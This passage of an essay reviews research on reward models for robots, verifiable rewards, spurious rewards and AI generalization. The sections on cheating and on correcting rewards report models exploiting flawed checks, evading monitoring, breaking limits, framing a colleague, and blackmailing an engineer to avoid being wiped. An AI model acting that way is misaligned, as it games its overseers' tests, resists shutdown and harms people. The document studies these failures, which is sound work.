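The same type of arm appears near both ends of the range, so an unfamiliar body can't be the main reason for the errors. Unfamiliar scenes may explain some of them. The training data included 2,384 examples from the collection with an error of 0.10, but fewer than 170 from each of the two with the largest errors. This doesn't explain everything, because the error was only 0.49 on a collection that supplied 97 training examples and 0.83 on one that supplied nearly 4,000. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on the table-setting videos,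 where the winner did so badly. Each of these collections supplied at most 100 test videos, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Some mistakes are easy for a person to see. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to a robot that had missed the handle and left the drawer shut, and a 2 to one that had opened it. When the task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, it gave a 5 to a robot that was still holding the monkey in the air. When the researchers had it describe the video of the shut drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and pulling. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers the usual sequence of events from partial evidence. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models of this kind also give contradictory scores to the same attempt when the instruction is paraphrased.

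### Training robots on the scores

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward models. For comparison, a person watched each attempt and gave a reward only after the robot succeeded. The table shows the success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
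| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| person watching | 75% | 90% |

A physical robot can evidently learn a lot from a reward model that has no body. The person's rewards worked better on both tasks, but with 20 trials the gap between 10 and 15 successes could be due to chance.

An untuned vision-language model can be a much worse source of rewards. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning an assembly task received rewards only from such a model. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model repeatedly classified the task as complete too early and the robot learned to produce whatever triggered that classification.

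Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, compared learned rewards with a simulator's own reward on tasks that their reward model had not trained on. The robot began with a success rate of 55.6%. Training on their learned progress score raised it to 58.9%, and training on the simulator's reward raised it to 60.7%. Of two other learned rewards, Robometer raised it to 57.4% and RoboReward lowered it slightly to 53.4%. This ranking is only suggestive, because each figure comes from one training run and the results varied by two or three points between evaluations. The simulator's reward added only five points, which left little room for a learned reward to fall short of it.

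Their tests on real robots showed bigger differences. For each of four tasks, they collected 60 attempts, scored them, and trained the robot to imitate those that scored well. When an untuned model did the scoring, good results on one task did not predict good results on others. Success at pulling a tissue from its box rose from 8% to 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18% and success at stacking a can on a cube fell from 43% to 32%. Scores from the specially trained model improved results on all four tasks, including drawer-opening, where success rose to 62%.

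### Transfer to a new body

A reward model trained on videos of some bodies may have to evaluate others. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. It estimates progress at each moment and the probability of success. During training it also learned to pick the better of two videos. This made the failures usable, because it is easy to tell that a successful attempt was better than a failed one even though it is hard to tell how much progress the failed one made. Liang and colleagues also played parts of successful videos backwards to teach the model what losing progress looks like.

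Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new attempts from three institutions. These covered six kinds of body, including human hands, and three were absent from the training data. In successful attempts, the model's estimate of progress rose almost in step with time, with a correlation of 0.94, about the same as on familiar robots. That test is fairly easy, since a model could do well just by raising its estimate as time passed. A harder test was to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Robometer scored 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, equivalent to ordering about 82% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. RoboReward's best score was 0.50. These results combine familiar and unfamiliar bodies, but Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train a type of arm that was absent from its training data. On two tasks, the arm succeeded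 on average 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative reward.

This kind of transfer is less surprising when the task is defined by the state of an object. An open drawer looks much the same whichever gripper pulled it, so the reward model can ignore many details of the robot. Judging an attempt in progress is harder. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that robots differ in how they move and touch things, which actions they can perform, and where their cameras are. They recommend adding signals from force and touch sensors, because cameras can miss an unstable grip or the first moment of lost contact. If the task also includes keeping the motors cool, an ordinary video of the drawer won't show whether the robot is doing that.

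Pretraining on images and text seems to have contributed much to Robometer's transfer. Liang and colleagues trained another network on the same million attempts without starting from a pretrained vision-language model, and its score for ordering new attempts was 0.01, no better than chance. This network was also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

In a test on a real robot, training with Robometer raised success at one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, while training with RoboReward reached 55%. Liang and colleagues traced the difference to RoboReward often giving full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer had a similar fault.

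### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The robot first learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward, and then practised for about 5,000 attempts, with a reward at the end of each.

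Some robots received Robometer's estimated probability of success as their reward, and others received RoboReward's score. A third group received a measured result, the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm, up to a maximum of 1. Everything else was the same. On 512 test attempts, the robots' success and wrong-drawer rates changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Reward | Successes (17.2% at first) | Wrong-drawer failures (14.1% at first) |
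|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| measured opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The figures for Robometer and measured opening come from five training runs each. When Luo and colleagues added three more runs of each, every run with Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures by at least 7 points, and no run with measured opening increased them by more than about 4.

Robots from these simulations were then tested on a real cabinet, without further training. In 120 trials of each kind, the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and 10.0% after training on the measured opening. The success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0% respectively. The 14-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two training methods is unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain (95% interval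 about 4 to 25 points).

An engineer could easily have missed the problem, because the robot's success rate rose. Robometer also passed the usual test of a reward model. Given one success and one failure from the untrained robot, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance. The overall figure stayed high because in 83% of failures the robot had opened neither drawer far enough to count, and these cases were easy to tell from successes.

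Luo and colleagues found the cause by scoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores for opening either drawer fell almost to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", robots that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not identify which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward made the same error.

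### How the scores change the robot's behaviour

Robometer did not rate wrong-drawer failures above successes in this experiment, so it may seem odd that training made them more common. The explanation comes from the mathematics of training with a penalty for drift, the same kind that engineers use for chatbots. If β (beta) is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score/β)

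The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the shares to add up to 100%. Here are the robot's true starting shares with invented scores and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × exp(score/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right drawer | 17.2% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 69.7 | 34% |
| wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 51.7 | 25% |
| other failure | 68.7% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 83.9 | 41% |

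Opening the wrong drawer scores less than opening the right one but far more than most of what the robot does, so training makes both more common and other failures rarer. When training changes the robot's behaviour only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average over all attempts, which is 0.28 in this example. Robometer's actual average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. If the wrong drawer had scored only 0.10 in the example, its share of attempts would have fallen to 10% and the success rate would have reached 41%.

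Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the score of each of the untrained robot's attempts. It predicted that training on Robometer would raise the success rate by 9.7 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The second figure is too low, probably because the formula only accounts for existing behaviour becoming more or less common, while a robot also learns new behaviour during training.

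A smaller β allows the robot to drift further. If the wrong drawer scores slightly higher than the right one, the result depends heavily on how far training goes. Swapping the two invented scores gives:

| β | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

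Success rises and then collapses, as it does when chatbots are over-optimised. Luo and colleagues saw the collapse when they used a simpler training method on a robot whose wrong-drawer attempts scored higher. In one run, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to correctly predict results on a second task before any training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a cube of nearly the same red nearby. At first it chose between the cubes mostly by their position. Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often only if that cube stood in the favoured position. Wrong stacks rose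 from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was there, and fell from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped.

### What the reward model lacked

The measured reward worked better, but it tracked only the position of a drawer, not the condition of the robot's body. If anything, the experiment supports the moderate claim that measured consequences are enough. It does not test whether an agent needs a vulnerable body.

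The moderate claim gets less support than the first results suggest, because Luo and colleagues also repaired the learned reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned the drawers not named in the instruction to their starting positions, rendered the images again, and scored them with the same Robometer. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer when told to open the middle one, the new images showed the middle drawer closed and the upper drawer in its starting position. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training on the measured reward. On the real cabinet, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8%. Rendering the images again without moving the drawers back did not help, so the benefit came from removing the effects on the wrong object. Repairing the reward therefore required help with tracking which object moved,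 but no body or further training for Robometer.

A defender of measured consequences can fairly reply that the repair also used a measurement. Putting each drawer back requires knowing where it started, which a simulator records exactly. No one can run the procedure on ordinary kitchen video, although robots that learn from it in simulation can work in a real kitchen.

Another experiment tested whether a reward model trained on measured results could score attempts without them. Luo and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Its only inputs were features from the robot's cameras, so it had no access to the positions of the drawers or the robot's joints. They then used its output as the reward for a different starting robot. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.2, compared with 13.3 and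 1.6 for a measured reward. The camera images therefore contained enough information to tell the drawers apart. The classifier had learned from measured results but did not need them to score new attempts. However, it had learned to judge only one task on one cabinet, so there is no reason to expect it to work for a different task, such as folding towels.

Luo and colleagues suggest a check before training for engineers who can't measure results during it. The untrained robot makes a few hundred attempts, people label the videos, and the engineers see whether the learned reward scores any important failure above the attempts that failure could replace. People need to label only these few hundred attempts, not the 5,000 that follow. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, but it can only find failures that somebody has thought to label and that the untrained robot already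 produces.

People had to design the measured reward, much as they have to choose the set points for an agent with simulated needs. They decided that 54 mm counted as open and that the other drawers didn't matter, so a robot that opened both the middle and upper drawers received the full reward. After training on this reward, the share of all attempts, successful or not, that pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm rose by 5 percentage points. Whether that is a fault depends on what the cabinet's owner wants.

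A stricter measurement can also worsen results. Luo and colleagues tried a reward equal to Robometer's score when no other object had moved more than 1 mm, and zero otherwise. In 85 of its 88 successes before training, the robot had nudged another drawer further than that, so nearly every success would have earned zero. After training with this reward, the robot succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts.

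## Language agents rewarded by measured results

Progress towards getting fitter is harder to measure than whether a drawer is open, but Silver and Sutton think the world offers many partial measurements. A health assistant could be rewarded based on the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily activity. A science agent looking for a stronger material could be rewarded based on the tensile strength that a simulator calculates, and one working on global warming based on measured carbon dioxide levels. All of these signals are environmental feedback, including heart rate, which comes from the user's body rather than the agent's.

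Rewarding an agent on a single measurement would not make it a useful general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest making the reward adjustable. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output one number, the reward. The user's goal would determine which measurements count towards the reward, and the user's later satisfaction would be used to correct how the network combines them.

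In an invented example, the network starts by giving one point for every thousand extra steps and one for every extra hour of sleep. Hard training then scores higher than gentle training, so the agent recommends it. After two weeks the user reports being exhausted, and the network triples the points it gives for sleep.

| Plan | Extra steps a day | Change in sleep | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
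|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard training | 4,000 | −1 hour | 3 | 1 |
| gentle training | 2,000 | +½ hour | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The agent learns from measurements every day, but the reward changes only when the user occasionally comments, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning. Because the user has tried the plan, these comments also reflect its consequences.

Silver and Sutton argue that agents need measurements to correct the errors they learn from people. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each theory by testing it against the world. This is a good argument about facts, but it does not carry over easily to values, because an experiment cannot show how many steps an hour of sleep is worth.

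### A program as the judge

Mathematics and programming suit the proposal best, because a computer can check the result. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Engineers now train language models in a similar way, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

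1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks each attempt. It may run tests on computer code, compile a formal proof, or compare a final number with the known answer.
3. Each success earns 1 and each failure 0.
4. Training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that rewarding measured results removes the need for a separate reward model. The usual algorithm, also used in the training on medical rubrics, compares the model's attempts at the same problem, so the model learns only from problems it solves on some attempts but not others.

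Checking a number against an answer key is a borderline case of environmental feedback, because the answer has no effect on the world or on a program. It still differs from a rater's opinion in a relevant way, since a confident tone can't make a wrong number match the key.

### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared this kind of training with imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce correct worked answers. They used an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, and gave both methods the same amount of computation. One task was to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such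 as "northeast" and was tested on relative ones such as "slightly right". The prompt stated the new rule each time.

The table shows success rates under the new rules. For navigation, they are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
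| navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Imitation made the model worse at every task. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so steep that the model probably kept answering "northeast" when only relative directions counted, rather than losing its ability to navigate. Reinforcement learning improved results on every task, though the model still succeeded only 15% of the time at the card game with the new rule. Gains were larger when the tasks' appearance changed rather than their rules. Training on routes in New York raised the model's success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning, but lowered it to 11.1% with imitation.

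Reinforcement learning could do this only after some imitation training, because otherwise the model rambled and the checker could find no answer to score. But when imitation training went on too long, the model kept applying the old rule even after reinforcement learning.

After a wrong answer, the checker sent the model a message describing the error, and the model could try again. With ten checks per problem, success at the card game under the new rule rose by 6 percentage points, compared with half a point when only one check was allowed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from practice at correcting mistakes, which needs feedback during the task as well as a reward at the end.

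It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from measured results and how much from the choice of examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the examples that a model imitates. It notes that small models can sometimes reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning. The stronger model may itself have been trained on measured results, in which case the small model could benefit from those results indirectly.

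### Rewards from a coin toss

If measured results teach a model to reason, replacing them with coin tosses should teach it nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. At first it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. They then trained it on other problems with five different rewards:

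| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss | 21.4 |
| any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen at random improved it almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. Random rewards rarely helped models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, so Qwen's gain must have come partly from what it had learned beforehand.

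One possible explanation is Qwen's habit of working through problems in Python code without running it. Before training, Qwen did this in about 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on any of the useless rewards raised the share of answers in code to about 90% or more. But if nothing else had changed, using code every time would have raised accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Unless the answers in code also got better, the habit can explain at most about half of the effect of the coin-toss reward.

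In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. The training algorithm stops pushing a word's probability up or down once it has changed by a set fraction. If that fraction is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.05 can rise to 0.06 or fall to 0.04 before the limit applies. A word with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. For words that are already likely, the limit therefore restrains only downward pushes, so random pushes do not cancel out and the model does more of what it already did.

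Wu and colleagues found a simpler reason to distrust the gains. Qwen had evidently seen many of the test problems during its original training, and useless rewards may have made it better at recalling the answers. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a set of problems published after Qwen's release, its figure was zero. Shao and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On a 2024 mathematics exam, rewards assigned by coin toss raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which Qwen could not have seen, rewards other than those for correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

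To remove the effect of memory, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on new, computer-generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable without any reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more emphasis on the safety limit as an explanation, which it says makes the model's choices less varied, and reports that its training problems did not overlap with the known sources of Qwen's training data. But Qwen could still have memorised the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the shift from reasoning to recall in particular layers of the network.

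The coin-toss results therefore show that a better test score after such training is weak evidence that the model learned from the measurements, unless the same training with random rewards produces a lower score. They don't show that measured results are useless.

### Unfamiliar games and paid work

Tests that a model could not have memorised give a better idea of how far its competence generalises. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

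ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this changed quickly. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry its own notes from one move to the next. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out the games' mechanics and wrote them down as logical rules in its own shorthand.

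The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human standard, so it measures how efficiently the agent learns a game as well as whether it wins. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* adds that the agent never sees its score during play, only the state of the screen and the level number. An agent can therefore learn a new game from environmental feedback without receiving a reward there. It still has to see the results of its moves and remember what it concluded from them. The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its long history.

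The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for that model and 17.9% to 21.3% for three others.

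These results make much of what Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 out of date. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", but the best agents now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person. He also described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He suspected that companies were designing their training tasks to resemble the tests. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, when another student who practises for 100 hours does nearly as well and has the better career.

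His remark still holds only for the amount of training needed to reach this competence. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text that a language model trains on, and neither test counts that earlier training. An agent also still falls short of a professional on 59% of freelance projects. But these agents have no bodies, so their success is strong evidence that competence in new situations does not require a body. It is weaker evidence that rewarding measured results produces this competence, because developers also train such agents on text and human preferences.

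### Cheating that spreads

An agent can become very good at new tasks while pursuing the wrong goal. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the models did not misunderstand the task. When asked, they could tell that users would not want them to exploit the scoring, and they disowned the strategy, but the judgement they stated did not control what they did.

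In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in this way on programming tasks also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models. They built programming tasks whose checks had known flaws, and told the models about the flaws in one of two ways.

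In the first version, the prompt described the flaws and included an instruction not to exploit them. All four models still learned to exploit them under most training settings, because the reward for passing the check had more influence than the instruction.

In the second version, the models learned about the flaws from some 70,000 invented articles, and the prompt did not mention the flaws. Two of the four models learned to cheat. Their average misbehaviour score on the unrelated tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% across two training runs each. Most of this came from a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where the rate ranged from 15% to 65%.

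Golechha and colleagues call the wider misbehaviour inconsistent, and their comparisons support this. One of the two models that cheated also behaved slightly worse after training on the same tasks without the flaws, so cheating may not explain all of its misbehaviour. Two models behaved worse after reading the articles, before they received any reward. In a third version that combined the articles with the prompt, the largest model cheated and then scored better on the unrelated tests than before. Learning to cheat can evidently lead to wider misbehaviour, but whether it does depends on the model and on what it has read.

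Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a more definite pattern in a larger experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that they knew to be open to cheating. In later simulations, the model broke explicit limits on what it could touch, interfered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring to get a high score. The original model never made unauthorised attacks in these simulations. But the trained model behaved well when a test had no obvious grader or when misbehaving could not earn a high score.

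This model's values did generalise, but they were not the ones its developers intended. It had learned to satisfy whatever was grading it, and it did so in situations far from its training tasks.

The obvious remedy is to repair the checks, and Qi and colleagues recommend putting a lot of effort into finding flaws and monitoring training. They expect some cheating to slip through, so they also recommend inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable in this exercise. The reward stays the same, but exploiting the check is no longer disobedient, so training should be less likely to teach the model a general disregard for what people want.

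### Measured and still wrong

Repairing the checks would not solve everything, because an accurate measurement can still be the wrong target. A beta blocker lowers resting heart rate without improving fitness. A health assistant rewarded for lowering it could therefore earn a high reward by recommending a beta blocker, even if the heart monitor worked perfectly.

Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes the same problem for programs that check answers. A checker that evaluates only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. If guessing is easier, training does not favour the derivation. A model that learns to guess will do worse on new problems, but the checker cannot detect this in advance. Software tests have a similar gap because they cover a limited number of cases, so a program can pass them all and fail on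 the next one.

Formal proofs are the best case for rewarding agents by measured results. A proof checker examines every step, so a proof that compiles establishes its statement. But it does not check whether the statement is the one the mathematician meant to prove. Someone has to get the statement right beforehand.

Measurements are harder to game than human ratings, but they leave out whatever nobody thought to measure. A rater who reads "take this drug to lower your heart rate" might object without waiting for the result. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward is meant to combine the two, so that the agent learns daily from measurements and people notice when those measurements are misleading it.

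### Can people correct the reward in time?

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of bodily predictions offered one explanation of the salt lever, agrees with Silver and Sutton that learning from experience will produce very capable agents, but he denies that an adjustable reward would make them safe. Even if the network can mix a hundred measurements in any proportions, choosing among the mixtures doesn't help if a powerful enough agent would do something terrible to maximise every one of them. An agent rewarded for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps might do best by forcing the user to exercise. Adding the user's reported happiness to the reward gives the agent a reason to control what the user reports.

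Byrnes's second point is that an agent chooses between plans using its learned value function, which the reward corrects only after the agent has acted. Many people refuse an addictive drug, although it would feel wonderful, because their present values count addiction as bad. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward. This is admirable in a person, but an engineer should worry about an agent that protects its present values from correction in the same way. If the agent plans to escape or change its own reward, correcting its values after it has acted is too late.

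Silver and Sutton's best reply is that the reward doesn't have to be right the first time. People already change the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them. They argue that an agent told to make paperclips would cause concern long before it used up the Earth's resources, and its reward could then be changed. Learning from the physical world is also slow, which gives people time to react. A drug trial, for example, takes months however clever its designer is. Silver and Sutton accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

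Byrnes accepts that programmers can currently fix a bad reward by changing it and retraining the agent, as they do when a simulated racing boat collects points by driving in circles. He expects this method to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat their intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well for as long as they could still stop it, so the signs of concern that Silver and Sutton rely on would never appear.

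The Claude model that learned to cheat is some evidence for each side. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or pursued reward beyond the task at hand, so it was not the long-term schemer Byrnes has in mind. But they also found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. People can correct a reward step by step only if they notice each mistake, and even specialists who had caused this problem on purpose would have struggled to see it without a special test. Silver and Sutton's reply therefore depends on a reliable way of detecting bad aims, which user satisfaction alone does not provide.

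The problem Byrnes raises would remain even if the agent had a body. A callous person has a body, feels pain and hunger, and can predict very well what will hurt somebody else. According to Byrnes, such a person lacks the innate social drives that make other people's approval and welfare rewarding in themselves. He thinks a reward with the same effect probably exists for machines, but that nobody yet knows how to write it. He also thinks language models have so far partly avoided the problem, because training on human text leads them to reproduce human behaviour, including kindness, without any reward for it.

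## Language models taught values through text

Byrnes's remark about kindness suggests a test. If language models pick up good conduct from human writing, engineers should be able to improve their conduct by training them on better text. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in staged dilemmas. In the best known of these, a model that handles a company's email reads that an engineer is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the wipe.

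Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in Claude's training. Nearly all of its training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chats in which it had no tools. They think that in a situation unlike those chats, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

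### Advice, documents and stories

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas much like the tests, paired with answers in which the AI behaved well. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training examples | Million tokens | Misbehaviour |
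|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22% |
| similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and explains its ethical reasons | 30 | about 3% |
| more of the same | 85 | about 1% |
| advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation made little difference until the examples also gave reasons. The researchers got those reasons by telling the model that wrote the examples to be open and to weigh its obligations, then deleted this instruction before training.

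The advice differs most from the tests, because a person faces the dilemma and Claude only comments on it. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the grid automatic defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but leaves the choice of limit to the people responsible. Another copy of Claude then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and act. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without this rewriting, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

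Training a model on close copies of the tests improved its test results but not its results in separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

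In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues started from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They trained it on invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then added a small set of ordinary conversations so that it could chat. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many of them described how an AI character dealt with difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories have to portray good mental health, as many of theirs did, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

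Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests they had not just learned to recite it. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. They seem to have learned some of the material as facts about a character called Claude, without fully applying it to their own behaviour.

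The improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, at least in a smaller Claude model. Making that later training more varied by adding descriptions of tools to chat exercises also made misbehaviour fall faster, although the model never needed the tools.

Better text therefore largely fixed a failure in an unfamiliar setting. This may not show that text is enough, because the tests were staged and involved obvious wrongdoing, and nobody compared the advice with an equal amount of training on measured results. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Some models learned to cheat in this way on programming tasks with flawed checks.

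By May 2026, Anthropic had used the better methods on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these tests. But Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out situations where it would choose to do something catastrophic, and that it isn't yet clear whether the methods will still work on more capable models.

### How experience gets into text

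The argument that a language model can inherit the results of bodily feedback is that it learns to predict text written by people who have had that feedback. It can better predict how a sentence continues after "She bit into the pizza straight from the oven and" if it has stored, in some form, that melted cheese burns mouths, that burns hurt, and that people with burnt mouths reach for cold water. Over billions of sentences, good prediction requires something like a summary of what people have found pleasant, painful and dangerous.

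If this is right, models should agree with people about experiences that people often describe, and agree less about those that people rarely describe. People born without pain showed a similar pattern when they judged other people's injuries.

Researchers test how closely language models agree with people by giving the models questionnaires that people have already answered. One question in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) asks how strongly the respondent experiences something by tasting it. A language model has never tasted anything, so it must answer from what it has learned about people's experience.

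Language models' ratings of emotional material often agree closely with people's. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o rated a standard set of emotional pictures. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89 for how pleasant the pictures were and 0.81 for how exciting they were. Its repeated answers varied less than different people's answers did, so it reproduces the average rating better than the range of ratings. Memory may explain some of the agreement, since the picture set dates from 2017 and GPT-4o could have seen the published ratings.

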